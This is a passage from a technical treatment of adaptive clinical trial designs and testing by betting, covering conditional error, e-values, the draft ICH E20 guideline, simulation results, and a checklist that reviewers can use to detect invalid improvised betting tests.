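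For example, suppose researchers plan 100 measurements with a standard deviation of 1, and will conclude that the true mean is above 0 if the z-score of all 100 is at least 1.645. After 50 measurements, the z-score is 1.0. The original test now has a 9.2% chance of reaching that conclusion if the true mean is 0, and a 54% chance if it is 0.2. The researchers consider 54% too low, so they decide to take 150 more measurements instead of 50 and test these separately at the 9.2% level, which raises the 54% chance to 87%.

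Researchers who choose the second sample size after seeing the first results can't pool the measurements from both stages and apply the usual cut-off. Michael Proschan and Sally Hunsberger, who introduced the conditional error function in 1995, calculated that doing so can raise a nominal 5% false-positive rate to about 11.5%.

The principle is also useful when a trial compares several treatments. Suppose a trial of two doses tests each at the 2.5% level. Halfway through, the z-scores are 1.2 for the first dose and 0.3 for the second, and the conditional errors are 0.058 and 0.007. The researchers drop the second dose. Brannath and Fischer explain that the researchers may then add the two conditional errors and use the first dose to test the hypothesis that neither dose works at a level of 0.065. They must also reject the separate hypothesis that the first dose doesn't work, but the level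 for that is 0.13, so it adds no difficulty. In betting terms, the two doses are accounts that began with half a unit each and now hold 1.16 and 0.13, and dropping the second dose moves its 0.13 into the first account.

The researchers must make any such change before they complete the original test, since afterwards the conditional probability of rejection is 0 or 1.

### Conditional error is capital

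Brannath and Fischer turn the two stages of an adaptive design into two betting scores:

E₁ = A/α and E₂ = ψ/A.

The first ratio, A/α, has an expected value of at most 1 because A averages at most α. The second, ψ/A, does too because ψ averages at most A once A is known. Their product is ψ/α, which is 1/α if the design rejects and 0 if it doesn't. Every two-stage adaptive design is therefore a pair of fair bets, the second of which pays either 1/A or nothing.

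The equivalence extends to any number of stages. Let Aₜ be the conditional error after stage t, where A₁ averages at most α and each later Aₜ averages at most Aₜ₋₁, given the earlier results. The betting score for each later stage is Aₜ/Aₜ₋₁, and the capital is Mₜ = Aₜ/α. Conversely, anyone with a betting test can treat the test as an adaptive design by setting Aₜ = min(α × Mₜ, 1). The Skeptic who held 3.47 after five days of betting against a weather forecaster has a conditional error of 0.05 × 3.47, or 0.17, so she can finish with one conventional test at the 17% level. To claim an overall error rate of 5%, she still needs one of the arguments that fit improvised bets into a complete strategy.

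Researchers don't need to know the number of stages in advance. Brannath and two colleagues showed in 2002 how to nest one combination test inside another. After p₁ = 0.08, the researchers could run a new product test at level 0.109, their conditional error, on two further studies instead of one. The product of the next two p-values then has to be at most 0.0228. If the second study gives p₂ = 0.10, the conditional error becomes 0.0228/0.10, or about 0.23, and the capital is 4.55. They may then run a final study at the 23% level or nest another test. At every stage they have to specify the next study and its conditional error function before they collect its data, just as Skeptic has to write down her next ticket.

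Nick Koning and Sam van Meer's *Anytime validity is free* (2026) takes the opposite route and derives a sequential test from a fixed one. Baas, ter Schure and van Rosmalen explain in *Adaptive Clinical Trials Based on Design-Optimal E-values with Automatic Curtailment* (2026) that Koning and van Meer divide the conditional probability of rejection by α and treat the result as a running betting score. In the example with 100 planned measurements, the score halfway through is 0.092/0.05, or 1.85. If the trial runs to its planned end, the score is 20 or 0, and the decision is the same as in the original test. Anytime validity is "free" in the sense that researchers gain the right to stop or redesign at any time and lose no power if they don't use it.

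They can also use the score to decide when to stop. In a trial of 50 patients that needs at least ten responses, if only two of the first 43 patients respond, the score is 0 because seven more responses would make only nine. If the thirtieth patient is the tenth to respond, success is certain and the score is already at its maximum.

### Spending the whole error allowance or keeping some capital

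The two approaches permit the same tests, but their users have different goals. Designers of adaptive trials usually try to make the type I error probability exactly α, because a lower probability would mean less power. This requires the final capital to be either 20 or 0. Betting testers accept other final amounts, and Brannath and Fischer explain the benefits of doing so.

They can pass their capital on to a new trial, whereas an adaptive design that fails to reject ends with 0, however close it came. (It can still yield an overall p-value. With first and second p-values of 0.08 and 0.12, Fisher's method gives 0.054, but this is no longer money that anyone can stake.)

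They can also choose the significance level after seeing the data. Suppose two drugs for the same disease both reach a score of 60, but one has worrying side effects. A regulator might accept the safer drug at the 5% level, which requires a score of 20, and demand the 1% level for the other, which requires 100. Some protection remains even when the level depends on the data. If each false rejection at level α counts as a loss of 1/α, the loss never exceeds the score, even when the tester always picks the strictest level the score allows, so the expected loss is at most 1. This guarantee concerns the average loss and isn't a type I error rate in the usual sense. An adaptive design cannot offer it, because it fixes α before the trial and its score can never exceed 1/α.

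Keeping these options open reduces power. If a bettor intends to reject when her capital reaches 20, any amount above 20 doesn't help her reject, and neither does whatever she has left if she finishes below 20. Brannath and Fischer show that a bettor who knows the distribution of her scores under the null hypothesis can often convert her test into a combination test that rejects in all the same cases and some others.

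Shafer's example with a standard deviation of 10, and a mean of 0 under the null hypothesis and 20 under the alternative, gives an idea of the gain. A Kelly bettor takes up to two measurements and rejects as soon as she has 20. Her power is 66%, but her true type I error rate is only 1.1%, far below the permitted 5%. To use the rest of the allowance, she can make two changes:

- After the first measurement, she rejects if her capital is at least 15.7 instead of 20.
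- Otherwise she converts the second measurement into an ordinary p-value and rejects if it is at most 0.064 times her capital.

The type I error rate is now 5% and the power is 87%, almost the same as the 88% of a fixed test on both measurements. The new test rejects whenever the old one would have. But its second stage is final, so she can't take a third measurement if it fails.

This improvement isn't always available, because there may be no way to use exactly 5% if the null hypothesis contains many distributions and none is the worst case at every stage. A fair bet needs only an expected value of at most 1 under each distribution, which is often easier to arrange than an exact p-value.

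### Burman and Sonesson's objection

In *Are Flexible Designs Sound?* (2006), Carl-Fredrik Burman and Christian Sonesson asked whether a controlled error rate is enough to make a test for a flexible design acceptable. They mainly objected that the usual tests give different weights to equally informative observations. In one case they described, the test leads to the conclusion that a mean is above 0 although the average of the observations is negative.

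For example, suppose the first 50 of the trial's 100 planned measurements add up to −3, a z-score of −0.42. If the mean is 0, the chance that the original test would still reject is now 0.3%. The researchers decide to take just one more measurement and test it at the 0.3% level. It comes out at 2.8, which gives a p-value of 0.26%, so they reject. They do so even though the 51 measurements add up to −0.2, because the last one counted about seven times as much as each of the others.

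In betting terms, the researchers had lost 94% of their capital and staked the remaining 6% on a long shot that paid 336 to 1. The error rate is still 5%, because such bets nearly always lose. But no bettor who consistently backed the same positive mean would have made money on these data. The objection therefore also applies to improvised betting, and Shafer's concession about lucky stabs in the dark can be used to answer it. The final bet implied that a measurement above 2.75 was certain, although the 50 measurements before it averaged −0.06, so a reader can reject the interpretation without disputing the arithmetic.

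Defenders of flexible designs can reply that nobody would cut a second stage from 50 measurements to one, and that a protocol can rule this out by setting a minimum size. With more realistic changes, the unequal weights reduce precision only slightly. When the researchers extended the second stage from 50 measurements to 150, each early measurement counted 1.7 times as much as each later one. This lost as much precision as discarding about 13 of the 200 measurements.

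A further safeguard, called a dual test, is to reject only if the conventional test on the pooled data also rejects. This can't raise the false-positive rate, since it only removes rejections, and it would have prevented the absurd result above. However, it reduces power somewhat, and the result again depends on how someone chooses to analyse the pooled data. These drawbacks seem acceptable in a confirmatory trial, because doctors and patients will look at the overall average whatever weights the statistician used.

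### What flexibility costs in simulated trials

Sokolova and Sokolov simulated 50,000 trials of a treatment that raises the response rate from 30% to 45%, with up to 200 patients in each group and 20 equally spaced looks at the data. They allowed a one-sided error rate of 2.5%, so a bettor's capital had to reach 40 times its starting value. The bettor considers one treated patient and one control patient at a time. Her capital grows by 31% if only the treated patient responds, falls by 31% if only the control patient does, and otherwise doesn't change.

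They compared this with a group sequential design, the standard method for trials with planned interim analyses. This design sets a very strict cut-off at the first analysis and relaxes it at each later one.

| Method | False rejections | Power | Average patients per group if the treatment works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting | 1.2% | 72.3% | 139 |
| Group sequential design | 2.5% | 86.1% | 140 |
| Bayesian rule, adjusted for repeated looks | 2.0% | 68.8% | 134 |
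| Ordinary p-value at every look | 14.8% | 93.3% | 74 |

The bettor had 14 percentage points less power than the group sequential design and used less than half of the permitted error rate. The power gap depended strongly on the size of the effect. With five looks, it was 2 points when the treatment raised the response rate from 10% to 30%, and 29 points when the increase was from 30% to 40%. The bettor's power also depended on her stake, falling from 72% to 12% when she risked 10% of her capital on each pair instead of 31%.

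Small effects are particularly hard for the bettor to detect. Sokolova and Sokolov also simulated a trial like the one that tested the steroid dexamethasone against COVID-19, in which 22.9% of treated patients and 25.7% of the others died. With 2,000 patients per group, the bettor's power was 31%, while a single fixed test with the same number of patients would have about 54%.

One of their conclusions appears to be wrong. They report that checking after every pair of patients cuts the power of the group sequential design to 10% and raises the bettor's to 75%. But in the same row, the group sequential design has a false rejection rate of 4.3%, although they meant to adjust it to 2.5%, so the adjustment evidently failed. A standard approximation, which treats the accumulating data as a continuous random path, puts the design's power at about 86% under constant monitoring. This kind of design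 loses little power from extra looks because its early cut-offs are so strict. The bettor's advantage is that she doesn't have to know in advance how often she will look.

Müller and Schäfer's principle can be applied to a group sequential design, and it permits unplanned changes without reducing the power of the original plan. The ability to change a trial midway therefore doesn't explain the gap of 14 points either. The gap comes from two options that the principle doesn't offer. The bettor can carry any remaining capital past the last planned analysis, and she can leave the significance level open.

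#### Bets designed for a trial that ends

Part of the gap is due to Kelly betting, which is the best rule for a test that might go on forever. Baas and colleagues looked for the best bets when a trial must end after a known number of patients. In one of their examples, a bettor has 12, needs 20, and has one patient left. Under the null hypothesis the patient responds with probability 0.5, so a winning stake doubles, but the bettor thinks the probability is 0.8. The Kelly rule stakes 60% of the capital, which yields at most 19.2, so the bettor can't succeed. Staking two-thirds yields 20 if the patient responds and leaves 4 otherwise.

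They extended this reasoning backwards from the last patient. For each amount of capital and each number of patients remaining, they calculated the stake that gives the best chance of reaching 20 if the treatment works. These stakes are generally larger than the Kelly rule's when behind and smaller when ahead.

The method was tested on early-stage cancer trials in which all 50 patients receive the new treatment. The null hypothesis was a response rate of at most 10%, and the alternative was 24.2%. An ordinary test rejects the null hypothesis if at least ten of the 50 patients respond. Kelly betting rejects it if there are ten responses among the first 44 patients or eleven by the end. In exact calculations, Kelly betting had less power than a standard adaptive design. Bets chosen to maximize power had more power than the standard design by the end, but they rarely allowed early success. Bets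 chosen to keep the trial short, subject to a power of at least 80%, needed about as many patients as the standard design. When the treatment didn't work and there was a single interim analysis, this version stopped about 70% of trials halfway, compared with fewer than 10% for the others.

The power-maximizing bets matched or beat the ordinary test, even though no graded bet can beat the best all-or-nothing bet. This is probably because responses come in whole numbers. The ordinary test's true error rate is only 2.5%, because rejecting at nine responses as well would raise it to 5.8%. A bettor who takes the patients one at a time can reject for some orderings of nine responses and not for others, and so use more of the permitted 5%. This gain is legitimate under the null hypothesis, but two trials with the same number of responses can then reach different conclusions.

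These bets also resemble fixed tests in that they often end with little or no money. Baas and colleagues suggest that starting a new experiment with a capital of 1 can then be more efficient than continuing. Under Shafer's rule, a tester who does this must count both stakes. Baas and colleagues think Kelly betting may still be preferable for trials with no planned end, where researchers keep adding treatments.

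### What regulators require

Drug regulators accept adaptive designs, but they want researchers to describe the possible changes in advance. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common standards, endorsed a draft guideline on 25 June 2025. The US Food and Drug Administration published it that September as *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025). The guideline defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on interim data from the trial's own participants, and it requires the protocol to specify the potential changes before the trial begins.

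The draft guideline explicitly leaves out unplanned changes, such as one that a data monitoring committee proposes after unexpected interim results, and changes based entirely on information from outside the trial. It doesn't forbid either, but researchers who make such changes can't rely on it to defend them, even if a conditional error calculation shows that the error rate is still 5%.

The draft allows considerable freedom within a planned design. To control the type I error probability, researchers must fix in advance their criteria for stopping early for success, or their rules for combining evidence across stages. They should also describe the rule they expect to follow when they adapt the trial, but the draft generally recommends methods that remain valid while "allowing flexibility to deviate from the anticipated adaptation rule". For example, researchers may plan to continue with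 whichever of two doses looks more effective, then find that both work equally well but the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. A combination test lets them choose the lower dose.

The same reasoning applies to stopping a trial that is going badly. The draft favors futility rules that researchers can override without raising the error rate. Fisher's product test without early stopping meets this standard. The version that rejects early when p₁ is at most 0.0233 does not, because its error rate is controlled only if researchers stop whenever p₁ is above 0.5.

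Some of the requirements go beyond controlling error rates. Researchers have to estimate the treatment's effect with little or no bias, and neither a betting score nor rejecting the null hypothesis gives such an estimate. They also have to keep interim results confidential. If the new sample size depends on the interim effect, anyone who knows the rule and the new size can work out the effect, and doctors might then recruit different patients. To limit this, the draft suggests using only a few possible sample sizes. A running betting score would reveal even more, so in a blinded trial only the independent monitoring committee should see it.

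Sokolova and Sokolov think that betting tests can satisfy American regulators on error control, but that reviewers may not know the method. They recommend presenting it as a planned sequential analysis with a single threshold, with simulations of its power. They also suggest running a betting score alongside a group sequential design that makes the decision. In their simulations of trials in which the treatment worked, only the group sequential design rejected in 14.1% of trials, and only the betting test rejected in 0.2%. The betting score would therefore seldom add a success, but it could preserve some evidence for later studies if the trial fell short.

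E20 is not yet in force, and the FDA labels its version "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* reports that the only final guideline the ICH adopted at its June 2026 meeting was an annex on good clinical practice, and that its next meeting is scheduled for November. *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that companies broadly welcomed the draft but objected to having to justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than fixed ones. EMA's *Overview of comments received on ICH E20 Guideline on adaptive designs* includes a request to explicitly recognize platform trials, in which researchers add and drop treatments during the trial.

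## Checking someone else's improvised test

An improvised test has no plan to compare it with, so a reviewer has to check every bet separately and then check that each one used only the money left by the one before. Recomputing the expected payoffs is the easy part. A bet can have fair-looking payoffs and still be worthless if the tester placed it too late, paid for it with new money, chose it using data the test doesn't allow for, or checked it against only some of the distributions in the null hypothesis.

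### Bets placed too late

Suppose a coin lands heads eight times in ten tosses, and the tester reports that she bet on every toss as if the chance of heads were 0.8. Each ticket paid 1.60 on heads and 0.40 on tails, so her score is 1.6⁸ × 0.4², or 6.9. The tickets look fair, since ½ × 1.60 + ½ × 0.40 = 1. But if she chose 0.8 because she had already seen eight heads in the ten tosses, she would have chosen 0.6 if she had seen six and 0.2 if she had seen two. A score calculated this way is never below 1, and its expected value for ten tosses of a fair coin is 4.7.

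Such scores grow quickly when multiplied. If she did this for ten batches of ten tosses, she would claim a score above 50 more than half the time, even with a fair coin.

A bet can also come too late even though nobody knows the outcome yet. Suppose a trial records whether each patient has improved after 6 weeks and again after 12. Under the null hypothesis, half the patients have improved at each point, and 80% have the same result both times. The tester looks at the 6-week results and then buys tickets on the 12-week results. Each ticket costs 1 and pays 1.60 if the patient's result stays the same and 0.40 if it changes. She says the tickets are fair because improvement at 12 weeks has probability ½. But given what she has seen, each ticket is worth 0.8 × 1.60 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 1.36. After ten patients her expected score is 21.6, even if the null hypothesis is true. A fair bet would use the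 probabilities given the 6-week results, which are 0.8 for staying the same and 0.2 for changing.

#### Time stamps and preregistration

A time stamp from someone other than the tester is the best protection against late bets. She can email each entry to a colleague or post it publicly. If she wants to keep it secret for now, she can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the text that would almost certainly change if she altered anything. (She should add some random characters to the entry, so that nobody can guess it and check the guess against the hash.)

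Researchers who preregister a study file their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, so readers can later compare the article with the plan. An improviser commits only to her next bet, which she may file minutes before the outcome.

The smaller commitment leaves some gaps. A time stamp proves that a bet existed by a certain time, but not that the tester didn't yet know the outcome, so the reviewer needs to know when the tester first had access to the outcome and to any related data. A time stamp also doesn't prove that the tester made no other bets. Before each toss of a fair coin, a cheat could file one ticket that pays 1.50 on heads and 0.50 on tails, and another with the payoffs reversed. If he shows only the winning tickets, all with genuine time stamps, his score after ten tosses is 57.7.

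To prevent this, the tester should announce the test and her starting capital before the first bet. She should also number the entries and include the hash of the previous entry in each new one, so that nobody can remove an entry without breaking the chain. She could still secretly keep a second chain, so the announcement should be public. Preregistration has the same weakness if researchers file several plans and mention only one.

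A reviewer can still use a test with one late bet by counting that bet's payoff as 1 if it was higher and leaving it unchanged if it was lower. The corrected payoff is never more than 1, so it can't inflate the expected score. In the five-day weather test, Skeptic's fourth bet paid 2.5. If she had placed it late, this correction would lower her final score from 3.47 to 1.39.

### Money added after losses

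Suppose a tester bets 1 unit at even odds and loses, bets 2 and loses, then bets 4 and wins. She has put in 7 units and got back 8, so she reports a score of 8/7, or about 1.14. The score counts all her stakes, but she added the second and third only because she had lost. Adding stakes after losses inflates her expected score, as it did for the tester who lost one 5% test and then put new money on another.

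| Result | Probability | Put in | Got back | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins the first bet | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Wins the second | 1/4 | 3 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Wins the third | 1/8 | 7 | 8 | 1.14 |
| Loses all three | 1/8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

She makes a profit 7 times in 8, and the average ratio is 1.48, although every bet was fair. If she had set aside all 7 units at the start, her score would be 8/7 with probability 7/8 and 0 otherwise, so its expected value would be 1. A score of 8/7 is right only in that case. If she committed just 1 unit, she went bankrupt on the first bet and her score is 0.

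#### The martingale index

Nineteenth-century casinos called such systems martingales, a different sense of the word from the one in "test martingale". Dimitrov and Shafer (2025), in *The martingale index*, measure how much of a bettor's apparent success comes from varying the amount of money put in. Let K be the total she puts in and G her net gain, so that her return is G/K. Then

E(G/K) = Cov(G, 1/K) + E(G) × E(1/K).

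The covariance is the martingale index. It is positive when she tends to put more money into the runs that go badly. At fair odds E(G) is 0, so the index equals her average return. For bets of 1, 2 and 4, the index is 10/21, or about 48%.

The most popular system was the d'Alembert. The gambler starts with a bet of 1 unit, adds a unit after each loss and subtracts one after each win, but never bets less than 1. If she loses 1, loses 2, wins 3 and wins 2, she is 2 units ahead after two wins and two losses. Harry Crane and Shafer explain in *Risk is random* (2020), a Rutgers–Royal Holloway working paper, that such systems win with very high probability and usually require little of the gambler's own money. The table gives Dimitrov and Shafer's figures for fair odds.

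| System | Martingale index | Chance of a profit |
|---|---|---|
| Double after each loss, up to 5 bets | 58% | 97% |
| Always bet 1, stop when 1 ahead or after 50 bets | 56% | 89% |
| d'Alembert, stop when 2 ahead or after 50 bets | 85% | 97% |
| d'Alembert, stop when 3 ahead or after 50 bets | 104% | 96% |

The effect is strong enough to hide bad odds. In American roulette, where the house keeps an average of about 5% of each bet, the last system has a martingale index of 205%, and the gambler's average return is still 91%.

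Dimitrov and Shafer also describe an executive whose projects resemble many research programmes. Each project costs 1 unit and gains 1 with probability 1/4. Otherwise it needs another 3 units, after which it gains 1 with probability 2/3 or loses all 4. The executive loses 0.25 units per project on average, even though the average percentage return is +12.5% and three projects in four make a profit. A laboratory that finds extra money only for its disappointing studies can deceive itself in the same way.

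These systems rarely produce a striking result in a single run. With bets of 1, 2 and 4, for example, the ratio can't exceed 2. The greater danger is that someone will multiply the ratios from several studies. The product of five such ratios has an expected value of 7 instead of 1.

#### Finding and removing the extra money

Shafer concludes in his 2020 slides for the Royal Statistical Society that testers must fix the amount they risk at the outset. To check this, the reviewer confirms that the capital before each bet equals the capital after the previous one, and that the bet's worst possible loss doesn't exceed that capital. Rising stakes aren't necessarily a fault, because a tester may risk a larger share of her remaining capital after a loss. A constant stake doesn't prove that she added no money, as the second row of the table shows. A record that gives each stake in units but omits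 her capital deserves suspicion.

If the tester borrowed, the reviewer can often still calculate a valid score. Wang, Koolen and Ramdas (2024), in *Testing by betting while borrowing and bargaining*, divide her capital by the leverage of every bet, which is the amount she staked divided by the amount she owned. Suppose she has 0.50, borrows 1.50 and doubles the total to 4. Her leverage was 2/0.50 = 4, so her corrected score is 4/4 = 1, the same as if she had doubled only her own 0.50. The correction always gives the score that the same tickets would have earned without loans. If she has lost everything, her score stays at 0 whatever she borrows.

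Wang and colleagues also tried raising the threshold for rejection according to the total borrowed. By their formula, a tester who has borrowed L units in total keeps her error rate at 5% if she requires 39.3 × (1 + L)² units before rejecting. She needs 157 units after borrowing 1, and 39.3 instead of 20 even if she never borrows. They prove that any rule based only on the total borrowed must raise the threshold above 20 even for testers who never borrow. Dividing out the leverage avoids this increase.

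### Decisions based on data outside the test

Some tests, like the portfolio manager's second test of volatility, are fair only for a tester who sees a summary of the data. A standard example is the t-test, which checks whether measurements have a mean of 0 when their standard deviation is unknown. Whether a bet on the size of a measurement is fair depends on that standard deviation, so the tester can bet instead on the ratio of two measurements, whose distribution doesn't depend on it.

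Suppose a ticket pays 4.88 if the second measurement has the same sign as the first and is between half and twice its size, and 0 otherwise. If the measurements are normally distributed with mean 0, the probability of a payout is 20.5% whatever the standard deviation, so the ticket is fair at a price of 1 for someone who sees only ratios. For someone who has seen the first measurement itself, the ticket's value depends on that measurement's size.

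| Size of the first measurement | Chance that the ticket pays | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Not known | 20.5% | 1 |
| 0.1 standard deviations | 5.9% | 0.29 |
| 1 standard deviation | 28.6% | 1.40 |
| 3 standard deviations | 6.7% | 0.33 |

Suppose the tester buys the ticket if the first measurement is between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value, and otherwise stops with her capital of 1. She doesn't know the standard deviation, and the null hypothesis allows every possible value. If the standard deviation is 1, her expected final capital is 1.15.

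Real sequential t-tests use graded bets on the same kind of ratio, so Grünwald and colleagues guarantee their tests only for stopping rules that use the same reduced data as the bets. *An iterated-logarithm price of anytime validity for log-optimal e-processes* (2026) proves a similar result beyond the t-test, for normal data with an unknown mean, where the expected score after two observations can exceed 1 once the tester knows the first observation.

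#### What survives and what doesn't

Stopping on the basis of the raw data doesn't raise the type I error rate of a threshold test, because Ville's inequality covers stopping for any reason. In the example, she has a 14.9% chance of ending up with 4.88, below the permitted 20.5%. But later studies can no longer safely build on her score. In *E-Statistics, Group Invariance and Anytime Valid Testing* (2022), a stopping rule that depends on the size of the first observation is harmless for deciding whether to reject, but multiplying the resulting score into later studies can break the error guarantee. If ten laboratories ran the ticket test one after another, each starting with the previous one's capital, their expected final score would be 4.2.

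An improviser who uses the raw data to choose her bets, not just to decide when to stop, also loses the error guarantee. Suppose she takes a fresh pair of measurements in each round and stakes 5% of her capital whenever the first is between 0.5 and 2 in absolute value. If the standard deviation is 1, her capital is certain to pass 20 eventually, even though the null hypothesis is true.

The insurance functions that Choe and Ramdas use can repair the score if only the stopping decision used extra data. This works because 1 divided by the peak capital is still a valid p-value for someone who sees everything. Their default function turns a peak y into

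(y − 1 − ln y)/(ln y)²,

so a peak of 1,000 becomes a score of 20.8. The loss is the price of using the extra data, and they prove that any function of the peak that works for all such tests must be an insurance function.

To detect the fault, the reviewer needs to know what the tester could see each time she chose a bet or decided whether to continue. The dates of the bets alone won't reveal it, because even in a faulty test she may have placed every bet before its outcome. If the test uses ratios, ranks or differences, it is safest for someone else to hold the raw data and send her only the summaries.

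Discarding information is sometimes necessary. Ramdas and colleagues give the example of testing whether the order of the observations matters. The null hypothesis, that order doesn't matter, contains so many distributions that no bet on the next raw observation can be fair under all of them and still make money. The tester can instead bet on a summary of the observations, or bet against different parts of the null hypothesis in parallel. The second approach creates a further problem for improvisers.

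### Null hypotheses with several distributions

A bet against a composite null hypothesis must have an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution in it, but testers sometimes check only the most typical one. Suppose a forecaster says that the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Skeptic thinks it is 0.5. If she bets against the midpoint of 0.7, her ticket pays 0.714 on rain and 1.667 on dry weather. The bet is fair if the chance of rain is 0.7, but at 0.6 its expected value is 0.6 × 0.714 + 0.4 × 1.667 = 1.095. If the chance of rain is 0.6 every day, which the forecaster allowed for, her expected capital after 34 days is 22 times her starting capital.

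She should have bet against 0.6, the value in the range closest to her own. Her ticket then pays 0.833 on rain and 1.25 on dry weather, so its expected payoff is 1 if the probability of rain is 0.6 and 0.917 if it is 0.8. The expected payoff is linear in that probability, so checking both ends of the range is enough. For more complicated null hypotheses, the tester has to prove that the expected payoff is at most 1 under every distribution in the hypothesis.

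#### E-processes

Some valid sequential tests don't satisfy this condition in every round. An e-process is a sequence of scores whose expected value is at most 1 under every distribution in the null hypothesis, no matter when the tester stops. Every test martingale is an e-process, but the reverse isn't true. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) points out that an e-process can be expected to rise from one round to the next.

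The usual way to build one is to play a separate game against each distribution in the null hypothesis and report the worst result. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a coin's probability of heads is either 0.25 on every toss or 0.75 on every toss, and the tester thinks the coin is fair. In the game against 0.25, her ticket pays 0.5/0.25 = 2 on heads and 0.5/0.75 = 0.67 on tails. In the game against 0.75, it pays 0.67 on heads and 2 on tails.

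| Tosses so far | Capital against 0.25 | Capital against 0.75 | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Heads | 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Heads, heads | 4 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Heads, tails | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The reported score is never higher than her capital in either game, so its expected value is at most 1 under both distributions. But the changes in the score aren't fair bets. After a first toss of heads, the score doubles on tails and falls by a third on heads. If the chance of heads is 0.25, the second toss multiplies the score by an average of 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 0.67 = 1.67.

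Now suppose a second tester sits out the first toss, still has 1 and decides to switch to this test. She multiplies her capital by the ratio of the new score to the old one, as she could with a test martingale. After heads and then tails, she claims 1.33/0.67 = 2. With a chance of heads of 0.25, her expected capital after two tosses is

0.25 × 1.67 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.17,

and by symmetry it is the same with a chance of 0.75. If she does this for 20 pairs of tosses, her expected score is 22. The first tester paid for the later gain when her score dropped to 0.67 on the first toss. The second tester collects the gain without having taken the loss.

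There are two safe ways to switch. A tester may multiply her capital by a new e-process that stays at 1 until the switch, by Ramdas and Wang's result on one scientist taking over from another. In the example, the second tester would start both games at 1 on the second toss. After either result, one game is at 2 and the other at 0.67, so she may claim only 0.67.

She can also keep a separate account for each distribution from the beginning and improvise in all of them, as long as each bet is fair under its account's distribution. Brannath and Fischer describe this construction in general terms. Her score at any time is the smallest balance. Keeping the accounts going can give a much higher score than starting again, because she takes the minimum only once. If the first tester started again after heads, her score after tails would be 0.67 × 0.67 = 0.44, whereas with continuous accounts it is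 1.33. With infinitely many distributions, she needs a formula for the smallest balance.

Brannath and Fischer say that most relevant hypotheses in clinical trials have powerful tests with a single fair bet per stage, so reviewers of those trials will seldom meet the problem. Elsewhere, a warning sign is a score that divides by the highest probability that any distribution in the null hypothesis gives to *all* the data so far. The reported score in the table has this form. The best-fitting distribution can change after each observation, so the ratio of two successive scores is generally not a fair bet. The record should state when each e-process started and give every factor in the final product, so the reviewer can see whether the tester joined an e-process partway through.

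### A checklist for reviewers

1. **Find the start.** Look for a public announcement of the test and its starting capital, and check that no numbered entry is missing.
2. **Compare the times.** Every bet must come before its outcome, and before the tester saw any related data that the forecast ignored.
3. **Recompute the expected payoffs.** Each must be at most 1 under the forecast, or under every distribution in a composite null.
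4. **Follow the money.** Each bet must start with the capital left by the previous one, and its worst possible loss must not exceed that capital.
5. **Ask what the tester could see.** If the bets are fair only given a summary, she must not have used the raw data to choose them or to decide when to stop.
6. **Look for switches.** If she moved to an e-process, it must have started at 1 when she switched, unless she kept a separate account for each distribution throughout.
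7. **Recalculate the score.** Multiply the payoffs yourself, use the final capital and not the peak, and include any parallel bets.
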